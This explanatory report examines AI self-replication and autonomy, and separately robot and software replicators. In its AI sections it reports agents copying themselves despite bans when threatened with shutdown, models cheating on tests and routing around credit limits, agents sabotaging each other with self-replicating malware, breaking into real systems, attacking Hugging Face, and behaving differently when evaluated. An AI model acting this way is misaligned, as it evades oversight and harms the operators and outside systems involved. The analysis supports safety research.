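A computer can run a model that still does poor work. After reading the study, Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls Saxton's home lights. The model's file was 768 megabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B. Saxton gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but it interpreted "about a third" as 33 and then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial with a much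 smaller model than Anthropic's, but a worm on similar hardware would have to avoid such mistakes through hundreds of steps.

### The eight questions for AI worms

| Question | AgentWorm's text | Toronto worm | GLM-5.2 on imitation Android devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run without step-by-step direction? | Yes, after the first message. | Yes, for a week. | Yes. |
| Does it choose its own means? | No. Its author wrote the text. | Yes. It devised an attack for each machine, but it used ready-made tools for copying. | Partly. It had to work out the installation, but the devices were open to anyone. |
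| Does it obtain what it needs to keep running? | No. The owners of the infected agents supply the model and the computer. | Partly. It could install its model on captured GPUs, but the week-long runs used the researchers' GPUs. | No. It ran on the researchers' server. |
| Does it set its own goals? | No. | No. | No. |
| Does it make a working copy? | Yes, with the help of the agent that reads it. | Yes, though copies on weak machines must call a model elsewhere. | No. It installed a smaller model. |
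| Can the copy make copies? | Yes, if the next agent also follows the text. | Yes, for up to seven generations. | Only with GLM-5.2 directing the work. |
| How much of the work do the surroundings do? | Nearly all of it. Agents read, save and send the text. | A good deal. The machines supplied the weaknesses and the basic software, and the researchers supplied the GPUs. | Most of it. The researchers supplied the server and left the devices open. |
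| Are differences between copies inherited? | A change to the text would be, if agents repeat it exactly. | A change to the program would be. | Not in the installed weights. |

The Toronto and Morris worms have the same answer in the last row, but it matters more for the Toronto worm because that worm can edit its own source code once it is on a host, while the Morris worm's program never changed. A copy that changed its program and then copied itself would pass on the change, whether or not anyone intended it. Because the worm could edit its code, Guan and colleagues did not trust its own records of where it had spread and checked each machine directly.

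## Do AI agents copy themselves without being told to?

The agents in the Fudan, Palisade and Toronto experiments copied themselves because researchers had told them to copy or spread. Their success rates measure how well they can copy themselves, but are little evidence of whether they would do so without being told. The AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise notes that a model with a perfect score on its tests would not necessarily attempt to copy itself spontaneously.

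Propensity matters more for autonomy. An agent that copies itself on instruction may be very skilled, but its goal came from whoever instructed it. The copying therefore doesn't show whether the agent sets its own goals, which is the fourth autonomy question.

An agent that copies itself without being told to may be pursuing a goal someone gave it or a goal of its own. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to keep the website running during a sale, and the agent starts a second copy of itself to handle the extra visitors. The owner never mentioned copying, but the agent did it to achieve the owner's goal. Pan and colleagues' agent did much the same when it copied itself after being ordered to keep a system operating. Now suppose the agent copies itself to a rented server after the sale so that the owner can no longer switch it off. If this serves no task that anyone gave it, the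 agent has a goal of its own. Repeated copying when the agent's task doesn't call for it would be good evidence of such a goal, and the evidence would be stronger if the agent's instructions forbade copying.

### Copying as a means to an end

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents will copy themselves whatever their goal is. His example was a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers take precautions, he argued, the robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself, even if nobody programs it to do so. These behaviors would help it win, because it can't play while switched off and can search more moves with more computers.

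A little arithmetic shows why the argument covers almost any long task. Suppose a task takes 100 days, and the server that the agent runs on has a 1% chance each day of shutting down for good. The agent finishes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it puts two copies on other servers that fail independently, the chance that at least one of the three finishes is

1 − (1 − 0.37)³ ≈ 75%.

The result is the same whether the task is proving a theorem or selling T-shirts, and the agent doesn't have to value its own survival.

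But Omohundro's argument assumes an agent that chooses the actions that best serve its goal. A trained language model may not work like that. Training strengthens behavior that earned a reward. If copying itself never earned the model a reward in training, it may not think of copying later, even when a copy would be useful. It may also have learned to stay within its instructions. Most tasks are also short. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds, and copying a large model takes longer than that, so the work would be done before the copy was ready. Omohundro allowed for some of this by describing the drives as tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. His argument is a good reason to test for self-copying, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular model will do.

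Training can also push a model toward taking extra resources. Wiblin (2026), discussing a report by METR, notes that companies reward models for finishing hard tasks by any means they find, and usually limit how much computing a model may use. More computing makes success more likely, so training can reward a model for getting more of it. In one of METR's cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had the password to an account for using an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account had run out of credit. Claude noted that the scorer would check only its answers, searched online for a free model and used that instead. This fits Omohundro's argument about resources, although Claude did not copy itself.

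### Copies of an overloaded service

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory studied whether AI agents copy themselves without being asked. They tested 21 agents built on 18 models from 2024 and 2025. They ran three of the models both with and without a reasoning mode. Each agent ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers whose management software starts or stops copies of a program on command. When a service gets more requests than it can handle, operators usually run more copies of it.

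In the overload test, Zhang and colleagues told each agent to keep its own workload at a healthy level and to take "appropriate measures" if it rose too high. The instructions did not mention copying. Each agent began as a single copy, and three copies were enough to solve the problem. The researchers ran the test ten times per agent and counted the runs that ended with more than three copies.

The shutdown test added an automatic process that kept removing copies of the agent's service to save resources. To keep the service available, the agent had to create a new deployment, a separately managed group of copies that the process would leave alone. For some of the agents, the table shows in how many of the ten runs each made more copies than necessary, by the paper's measure.

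| Model | Overload test | Shutdown test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 10 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 handled the overload by adding exactly two copies in every run, while Qwen-2.5-72B added an average of 6.6. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one of its ten runs. It made 38 new copies in total, and the other nine runs account for at most 18 of them, so that one run produced at least 20.

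Zhang and colleagues read their results generously when they conclude that more than half of the agents show "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". In the overload test, 14 of the 21 agents made too many copies at least once in ten runs, but only seven did so in at least half of their runs. The figures for the shutdown test are 11 and eight. Some of the other agents may have lacked the skill to copy themselves, since the two smallest Llama and Qwen-2.5 models never managed to make a copy in either test.

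The measure changed between the tests in the table, which may explain why the models seem to change places under threat. According to the paper's appendix, an agent in the shutdown test overdid it if it created unnecessary deployments. In one run, Qwen-2.5-72B repeatedly set its shrinking deployment back to nine copies, which evidently did not count. A run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet did count. The model created a new deployment with three copies, which was the right answer, then saw that the old deployment was still shrinking and created another three copies elsewhere. It seems to have misjudged whether the job was finished.

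Two variations on the overload test come closer to showing what an agent will do against orders. In one, Zhang and colleagues told the agent not to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources, which left it no obvious way to do its job. The number of runs in which o4-mini copied itself fell from nine to two. In the other, they kept the ban and added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced, and o4-mini copied itself in three runs. They see this as a "concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake". The number of runs with too many copies also rose, from none to two, but with ten runs per condition both increases could easily be chance.

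The study's best evidence of copying against instructions comes from the other models' results under the ban. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, but Qwen3-32B, without its reasoning mode, kept copying in nine out of ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4 added its usual two copies in every run, although the paper's text describes the Claude models in general as stopping. The ban was ambiguous, however, because a program can't run on a cluster without consuming some of its resources.

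Reasoning before acting seemed to help in the overload test. Qwen3-32B made too many copies in eight runs with its reasoning mode and in all ten without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so in five runs with reasoning and seven without. When a second copy failed to reduce the load, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode checked whether the copy had started yet. Without reasoning, it tended to increase the number of copies immediately. The PARC worm that kept replacing its crashed segments had a similar fault.

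Whether adding copies of a service counts as self-replication depends partly on what is copied. For the open-weight models, each new copy included the weights and the harness, so the answer to the first reproduction question is yes. For the company models, only the harness and its settings were duplicated, and every copy called the same remote model, as sub-agents do. In both cases, the agent gave a short command that it had permission to give, and the cluster did nearly all of the work. A human administrator would have given the same command, at least up to three copies. In one run, Qwen3-8B copied a different service instead of itself. It picked the first service on a list and raised it to five copies, then ten. Zhang and colleagues present this run as an example of excessive replication.

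The study therefore shows that some agents are careless with a tool that copies them. It is weak evidence that they want to copy themselves, because they could not complete the task without copies.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment that did not call for copying. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions by telling each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. All three ran on the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and had access to a fourth machine that held the program. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested, and each run lasted four hours.

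Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic says they used "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". It calls the conflict consistent but gives no separate figure for how often the agents wrote self-copying programs.

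It does report how the conflicts ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved at the four-hour limit. Agents that made peace often removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a person to step in. One agent, running on Opus 4.8, admitted that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had hidden.

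Anthropic's examples of malware are scripts that the agents wrote, just as Robert Morris wrote his worm. These scripts contain no weights and no harness, so they don't produce new agents when they copy themselves.

The malware is still better evidence about autonomy than the overloaded service. Adding copies is the standard fix for a busy server, but nobody would expect malware as a way to translate a program, and no instruction suggested it. The agents chose it as a means to a goal Anthropic had given them, much as Omohundro's argument would predict. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see whose version performed best and the losers gave up their assigned task, so an agent can evidently drop a goal as well as pursue it ruthlessly. Judging by the number of truces, the behavior seems to depend heavily on the model, though Anthropic warns that more capable models don't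 always cooperate better and can use force sooner.

### Official tests and real incidents

In the clearest official statement on spontaneous behavior, the British government reported that no model in the AI Security Institute's tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour" (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The institute's trends report defines self-replication more narrowly than usual, as models making new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". The results come from two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (18 December 2025).

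This is only partly reassuring, because the report's figures on self-replication come from RepliBench, which gives models instructions to follow. They are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do unasked. AISI also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for another kind of unprompted behavior, deliberate underperformance on tests. It found none, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. A model that might copy itself in ordinary use could likewise hold back during a test. AISI has also written that leading models may try to evade human control "under the right conditions".

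The statement is a year old and predates several incidents with newer models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had broken into real computer systems while the companies were testing them.

Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organizations' systems during security exercises, and none involved self-copying. It found a single instance of Claude at work in each run and no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise. One model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, but the package was a tool, like the scripts in the conflict experiment, not a copy of Claude. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as serious.

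The same investigation shows how hard it is to tell what an agent is trying to do. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could reach was a simulation, and Anthropic at first thought Claude really believed this. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased toward whatever let the model continue. An agent's own explanation for making a copy would need the same scrutiny.

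The agents in OpenAI's incident did not multiply, though the incident is easier to mistake for reproduction because so many took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them for a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents on the board were looking for ways to cheat on the test. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, lists the incident among three recent ones in which interaction between agents was important.

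One of these agents managed to pass its work on by sending its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent called it a predecessor and took over the research, so the project lasted longer than the first agent's budget allowed. The first agent didn't have to copy itself, because OpenAI had already started the successor.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an AI agent copying itself outside a laboratory on its own initiative. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that added copies without limit on a user's own cluster, but they give no source or details. If it happened as they describe, it was a case of runaway copying, probably an accident involving the same kind of command that their own agents overused.

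## How autonomous are robots, and can they reproduce?

A self-copying program runs on an existing computer, but a robot needs its own body, which people have to charge and repair. Copying a robot takes motors and electronics as well as files.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Once the passenger has chosen a destination, the car's software picks the route, lane and speed and decides when to brake or give way, without anyone approving each move. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the cars give more than half a million rides a week. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

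Waymo's self-driving cars still rely on people. When the software can't interpret a scene, it can request advice from a remote worker, but it keeps control of the steering and brakes. Depot workers plug the cars in, clean them and repair them. Waymo also decides where the cars may go. Before pausing all US freeway driving, it had allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

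In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety," according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Several cars had driven into a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then stopped freeway rides in every market. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, attributes this to cars driving into closed lanes and not staying stopped when police signaled by hand.

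The car that tried to pass the patrol cars chose its own means, though it chose badly. A driverless taxi meets the first two criteria for autonomy even when it makes mistakes, but it fails the other two because it relies on people for electricity and repairs, and because someone else chooses the destination of every trip.

### Copying the driver and building the car

Zeekr, a Chinese carmaker, builds Waymo's newest model, the Ojai, and Waymo supplies the driving system, as Nusca notes in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026). Technicians can load the software into a finished car in minutes, and the new car can then do what the others do, but building another Ojai body takes a car factory and all its suppliers. Copying the software also copies its faults, so one recall can cover a whole fleet.

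A robot's software could in principle copy itself to other robots over a network, as a worm does. But copying software doesn't create more robots, so the software would run out of robots to spread to. A robot reproduces in the full sense only if it also brings about a new body.

In 1958 the physicist Homer Jacobson listed what a physical self-copier needs. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it needs an adequate supply of ready-made parts that circulate freely, energy to assemble them, and one finished machine to start with. These conditions allow the surroundings to provide a great deal, and experimenters have usually made full use of that. Their machines differ mainly in how complicated the ready-made parts are and in who or what assembles them.

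### Penrose's blocks

The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, built the first known physical replicator in 1957. Lionel explained in 1959 (reprinted in Scientific American) that they wanted to start from simple bricks instead of "prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells."

The Penroses cut blocks in two shapes, A and B, from plywood or vulcanite (a hard rubber) and set them in a row on a track, where the blocks could slide but not pass each other. When the track was shaken, single blocks bumped together without joining. Then the Penroses added an A and a B already hooked together. The joined blocks sat at a tilt, and when they knocked into loose neighbors they tilted those too, so that the neighbors hooked together in the same way. The new pairs had the same order as the first pair, whether that was AB or BA.

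Lionel Penrose went on to design a machine that divides. It starts as two columns of blocks held together by two hooks. When a loose column joins one side, it releases the first hook and sets a catch that lets only one more column join. The fourth column releases the second hook, and the group splits into two pairs, each like the original. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the mathematician Edward Moore built a copy of the basic model in 1962 and found that it worked reasonably well.

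The blocks fail all four autonomy questions because they do nothing until somebody shakes them, but they do better as replicators. The Penroses required that the same units be able to form more than one design, but that only a design already present could multiply. The AB and BA pairs meet this requirement, so a difference between two seeds passes to their descendants.

### Robots made of finished modules

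In 2005, Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University built a robot that moved itself. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes the robot, which was made of cubes about 10 centimeters across. Every cube contained the same machinery and the complete program for copying, according to Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). Each cube was cut in half diagonally so that it could swivel, and electromagnets on its faces let it grip or release other cubes.

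One robot, a stack of four cubes, built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. It bent over and set its top cube on the table, then the remaining three cubes picked up new ones from two feeding points and added them to the first. A stack can't reach over another of the same height, so the half-built copy helped by standing itself up. People only refilled the feeding points, and the table supplied power through contacts on its surface.

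It is debatable whether the robot reproduced or just finished a job that the experimenters had nearly done. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) had described the extreme case, in which a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. A cube with a motor, magnets and a program is closer to the robot missing only a fuse than to a piece of plywood. Lipson answered that self-replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. Rabbits are good at it in a forest, poor at it in a desert and hopeless in deep space. His reply is fair, but it also implies that this robot was capable of self-replication only to a low degree.

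The cubes also had a weakness in inheritance. Every new cube came with the program already in it, so a change to the parent's program would not have passed to its offspring. Unlike von Neumann's machine, the robot moved cubes but did not copy instructions. In this respect the 2005 robot was inferior to the plywood model of 1957.

*Evolution of Things* (2011) made the same distinction. Robots could copy a structure if they had a reserve of modules, but copying the modules themselves was unsolved, "even in principle". That phrase is too strong, since engineers had already worked out on paper how a factory might do it, although nobody had built one.

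Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group produced the newest result. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a module made of two hinged triangular segments, with two motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a robot called a trilobite, and five make one called a seal. A parent robot crawls to spare modules nearby and docks with them one by one. The collected modules then fold from a flat layout into a new robot's body, and the two robots twist apart.

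The parent keeps all its original modules, and the offspring consists entirely of new ones, whereas the cube robot started its copy with one of its own cubes. The offspring could crawl and turn. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues report only one successful demonstration for each shape, and they have not tested whether an offspring can make a copy in turn.

The Columbia robots work in much less orderly surroundings than the cubes do. Their modules lie scattered about, and they carry their own batteries. But a person steers them with three commands (forward, left and right) and judges by eye whether each module has docked. The 2005 robot needed no steering because its cubes were always in the same two places. Neither robot can find scattered modules by itself.

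### Growing by absorbing parts

A robot can also take in parts without copying itself. In *Robot Metabolism*, another study from Lipson's group, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous robots need clever software and must also be able to sustain their own bodies. They set two conditions for a robot to have a metabolism. It must grow on its own or with help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts.

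Each robot module is a bar with a magnet at each end, and it can extend from 28 centimeters to 43. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the result folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In another test, a tetrahedron dropped a bar with a flat battery and replaced it with one it found.

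A person controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout. Even so, folding into the tetrahedron took dozens of attempts, while the team moved obstacles and the operator practiced. Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations with random commands to estimate what might happen without an operator. The flat shape that comes before the tetrahedron appeared in 44% of them, but the tetrahedron never did. They still conclude that the bars could "grow" on their own by acting randomly, given more runs and more time, though the simulations don't support this for the tetrahedron.

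In one test, a robot came close to reproducing. The robot, a tetrahedron with a walking stick, reached down through a slot, lifted a joined triangle and star, and held them while they closed into a new tetrahedron. After the last change to the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The new robot was not a full copy because it had six bars and lacked its helper's seventh, the walking stick.

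### Xenobots

Robots made of living cells hold the record for generations, though they may not count as robots. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took cells from frog embryos and let them clump into spheres of about 3,000 cells. The spheres grew cilia, tiny beating hairs, and began to swim. The team put 12 of them into a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming spheres within five days. The researchers moved these offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells, where some of them produced offspring too.

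When the team left loose cells alone in a dish, no new spheres formed, so the swimmers did cause the copies to form. But the lines died out after one new generation in four of five trials, and after two in the fifth. Each generation was smaller than the last, until the piles of cells were too small to become swimmers.

Kriegman and colleagues then used artificial selection in a simulation to find a body shape that would reproduce for more generations. The result was a C with a narrow mouth, which Kriegman compares to Pac-Man in the University of Vermont's *team builds first living robots*. Clusters that the researchers sculpted into this shape by hand averaged three generations, up from 1.2, and reached a maximum of four, but the researchers ran only three trials.

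The C-shaped parents produced spherical offspring. The better shape gave the family a larger first generation, but the offspring did not inherit it. Similarly, a comment added to the end of the self-printing line of Python changes the parent program but is missing from the copy it prints.

The researchers who made xenobots disagree about what they are. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman describes a xenobot as a self-powered and self-replicating robot, Michael Levin calls it a "proto-organism", and Douglas Blackiston avoids the word "robot". The frog cells that xenobots are built from are far more complicated ready-made parts than Cornell cubes. Each cell already contains an energy store and the machinery for growing cilia, so a xenobot only has to push cells into a heap to reproduce.

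### Making the parts

Unlike the cube robot, which assembles copies of itself from ready-made parts, RepRap makes some of the parts for its copies. It is a 3D printer, which builds objects from layers of melted plastic, and Adrian Bowyer began the project at the University of Bath in 2005. The first version could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owner had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, then assemble the new printer by hand.

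Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own parts and processes that a system can produce. NASA's 1980 summer study divides it into three requirements. Matter closure means the system can process material in every way needed to build a copy. Energy closure means it can generate enough power of the right kind, and information closure means it can control the whole process itself. A machine passes the test for closure of parts only if it could have made every one of its pieces, down to the last screw.

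The team applied these ideas to a factory on the Moon that would build more factories. The first, a "seed" of 100 tons, would land with robots that pave a site 120 meters across and put up a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would then dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts under the direction of a central computer. After a year of setting up, the seed would produce 100 tons of its own components every working year, enough for one copy. If N is the number of factories after T working years, then

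T = 1 + log₂ N,

which gives 512 factories after ten working years (the study counts these as 20 calendar years, with the factories working half the time).

The attraction of self-replicating factories was that their number could keep doubling. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts that an earlier NASA working group had considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. A factory that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years, while one that first made more factories would need less than 20.

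Even a small gap in closure would make this growth depend on cargo from Earth. Earlier studies of space factories that would not copy themselves estimated achievable closure at 90% to 96%, with Earth supplying the remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. If the lunar factory had a gap of the same size by weight, each copy would need 4 to 10 tons of cargo. In the tenth working year, when the number of factories rises from 256 to 512, the new ones would need roughly 1,000 to 2,600 tons, or 10 to 26 times the weight of the original seed. The cargo would have to double each time the number of factories doubled, and whoever supplied it could stop the growth by withholding it.

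Chips are the hardest parts for a self-copying robot to make. A chip weighs almost nothing, but making one takes a dust-free plant, very pure chemicals and some of the most complicated machines ever built. A robot that made its own chips would have to include such a plant and build another for its offspring, including the plant's lenses, pumps and control computers. Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own that must also be made. Motors are easier, but they still need insulated wire, accurate bearings and usually strong magnets. The neodymium for the magnets in the Columbia modules has to be mined and chemically processed. A printer that makes half its parts by number is therefore much less than halfway to making itself, because the parts it makes are the easy ones.

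The NASA team proposed to approach full closure in three stages. In the first, robot arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from ready-made units such as circuit cards and joints. In the second, the arms would start from smaller pieces, such as chips, motors and gears. In the third, they would also build the machines that make those pieces. NASA never funded the plan. The robots from Cornell and Columbia, whose modules are themselves small machines, are still at or below the first stage.

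The team also allowed for a factory that people on Earth would operate by remote control. It would copy its own physical parts but get its information from outside. The Columbia robots work this way on a laboratory floor.

### The eight questions for robots

| Question | Driverless taxi | Cube robot (2005) | RepRap | Xenobots | Columbia trilobite and seal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run without step-by-step direction? | Yes. | Yes, from a fixed program. | Only while printing. | Yes. | No. A person steers it. |
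| Does it choose its own means? | Yes, in traffic. | No. | No. | No. | No. |
| Does it obtain what it needs to keep running? | No. Depot workers charge and repair it. | No. The table powers it. | No. | No. They live for about two weeks on stored energy. | No. People supply charged batteries. |
| Does it set its own goals? | No. | No. | No. | No. | No. |
| Does it make a working copy? | No. | Yes. | No. It makes about half the parts. | Yes. | Yes, once for each shape. |
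| Can the copy make copies? | It makes none. | It should, since each cube holds the whole program. | A printer that a person has built from the parts can print more. | Yes, for up to four generations. | Nobody has tested this. |
| How much of the work do the surroundings do? | All of it. | Most of it. People supply finished cubes. | Most of it. People buy the other parts and assemble everything. | Most of it. People supply living cells and fresh dishes. | Most of it. People supply finished modules and the steering. |
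| Are differences between copies inherited? | It makes no copies. | No. New cubes arrive with their program. | Only through design files, which people edit and share. | Not the body shape. | No. People program the modules and choose the shape. |

None of these robots rates even a "partly" on the third question, as ordinary worms did. A worm can use almost any computer of the right type that people have already built and plugged in, while a robot needs parts that fit it. For a Cornell cube, that means almost only other Cornell cubes. The bar robots came closest when one of them replaced its dead bar, but a person at a keyboard found the spare.

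## Can self-copying programs evolve?

An AI agent that duplicates its weights exactly can multiply, but it cannot adapt by natural selection, which needs differences that descendants inherit. Suppose such an agent has spread to 1,000 computers, and the owners of 900 of them install a defence that stops it. The 100 surviving copies are no better at getting past the defence than the others were. They survived only because their computers didn't have it. If they multiply back to 1,000, the same defence will stop all of them.

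Random copying errors could supply the variation that evolution needs, but computers copy files almost perfectly, and a random change to an ordinary program usually breaks it. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that ordinary machine code is "brittle" because almost none of the possible sequences of instructions is a working program. Researchers who wanted programs to evolve had to build environments where random changes were less likely to break them.

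### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, designed a simulated computer called Tierra, whose language has only 32 instructions. In most machine code, a jump instruction gives the numbered position in memory where the processor should go next, so a small change to that number can send the processor to the wrong place. A jump in Tierra gives a short pattern instead, and the processor goes to the nearest pattern that fits it. Ray simulated the computer partly for safety. Programs that evolved directly on real machines might become worms that were hard to remove because their code kept changing, but a Tierra program is only data to the real computer.

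Ray wrote one 80-instruction program, the ancestor. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, requests a free block of memory that long, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs separately. Programs can read and run each other's code but not overwrite it. The system gives each program a little processor time in turn. When memory is about 80% full, the system starts removing programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. It also flips a random bit in one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and occasionally flips bits elsewhere.

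About 375 descendants of the ancestor soon filled the memory, and then parasites appeared. A single flipped bit could change the pattern that marked the ancestor's copying routine into the one that marked the program's end. A program with this error measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring had 45 instructions and no copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but when one searched for the missing routine, it could find a neighbor's and use that to copy itself. Because it had fewer instructions to copy, it competed well against its hosts.

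Some programs with 79 instructions then evolved resistance to this parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could get around the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the position and length of the hyper-parasite, so the parasite then spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

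Ray planned none of these relationships. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. But Ray's rules influenced the direction of evolution. If every program gets the same processor time per turn, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying sooner. Ray could remove or reverse that advantage by giving longer programs more time. The programs evolved only better ways to copy themselves or to exploit other programs' copying.

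### A complex function in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a later system, Avida, to study how evolution can produce a complicated ability. Each population started with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves. Programs got extra processor time for performing any of nine logic operations on numbers from their surroundings.

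The hardest operation, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times faster, while performing the simplest operations doubled its speed. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, and a program must use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, Lenski and colleagues rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations, and EQU never evolved, although these populations produced more distinct programs on average. Withholding the reward for just one or two simpler operations made little difference, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 such populations. Simpler operations were therefore necessary as stepping stones to EQU, but no particular one was required.

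Lenski and colleagues traced one lineage through the 111 steps that led to EQU. The first program that could perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. The program also used 22 of those 35 for simpler operations. The mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it, the program could no longer perform EQU.

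One objection is that Lenski and colleagues made success likely by rewarding the intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and their unsuccessful populations support this. The programs evolved their own methods, but the researchers decided that logic operations would earn processor time, and that choice matters when judging the programs' autonomy.

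### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida each started with a program that a person had written. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. They interpreted the strings as programs in an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The system repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as one program and separated them again, without rewarding any behavior. Since instructions and data shared the same string, a program could rewrite itself or its partner.

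Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random strings of bytes, and self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Such a program can be a short loop that copies its own string, one byte at a time, onto the string it is paired with. Takeovers happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. They occurred within the first 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 runs, so the starting strings rarely included a successful replicator. The researchers concluded that most replicators arose because programs modified themselves and each other.

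Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, weakened that conclusion in *BFF*. The team had previously recognized replicators only once they had taken over. Its new test checks whether an individual program can copy itself repeatedly into random strings. On average, the original system went through 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared, compared with 29 million when the researchers tried completely random strings. But when they drew about half of the bytes from the instructions, they needed only 450,000 strings. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, although a replicator needs it to spread.

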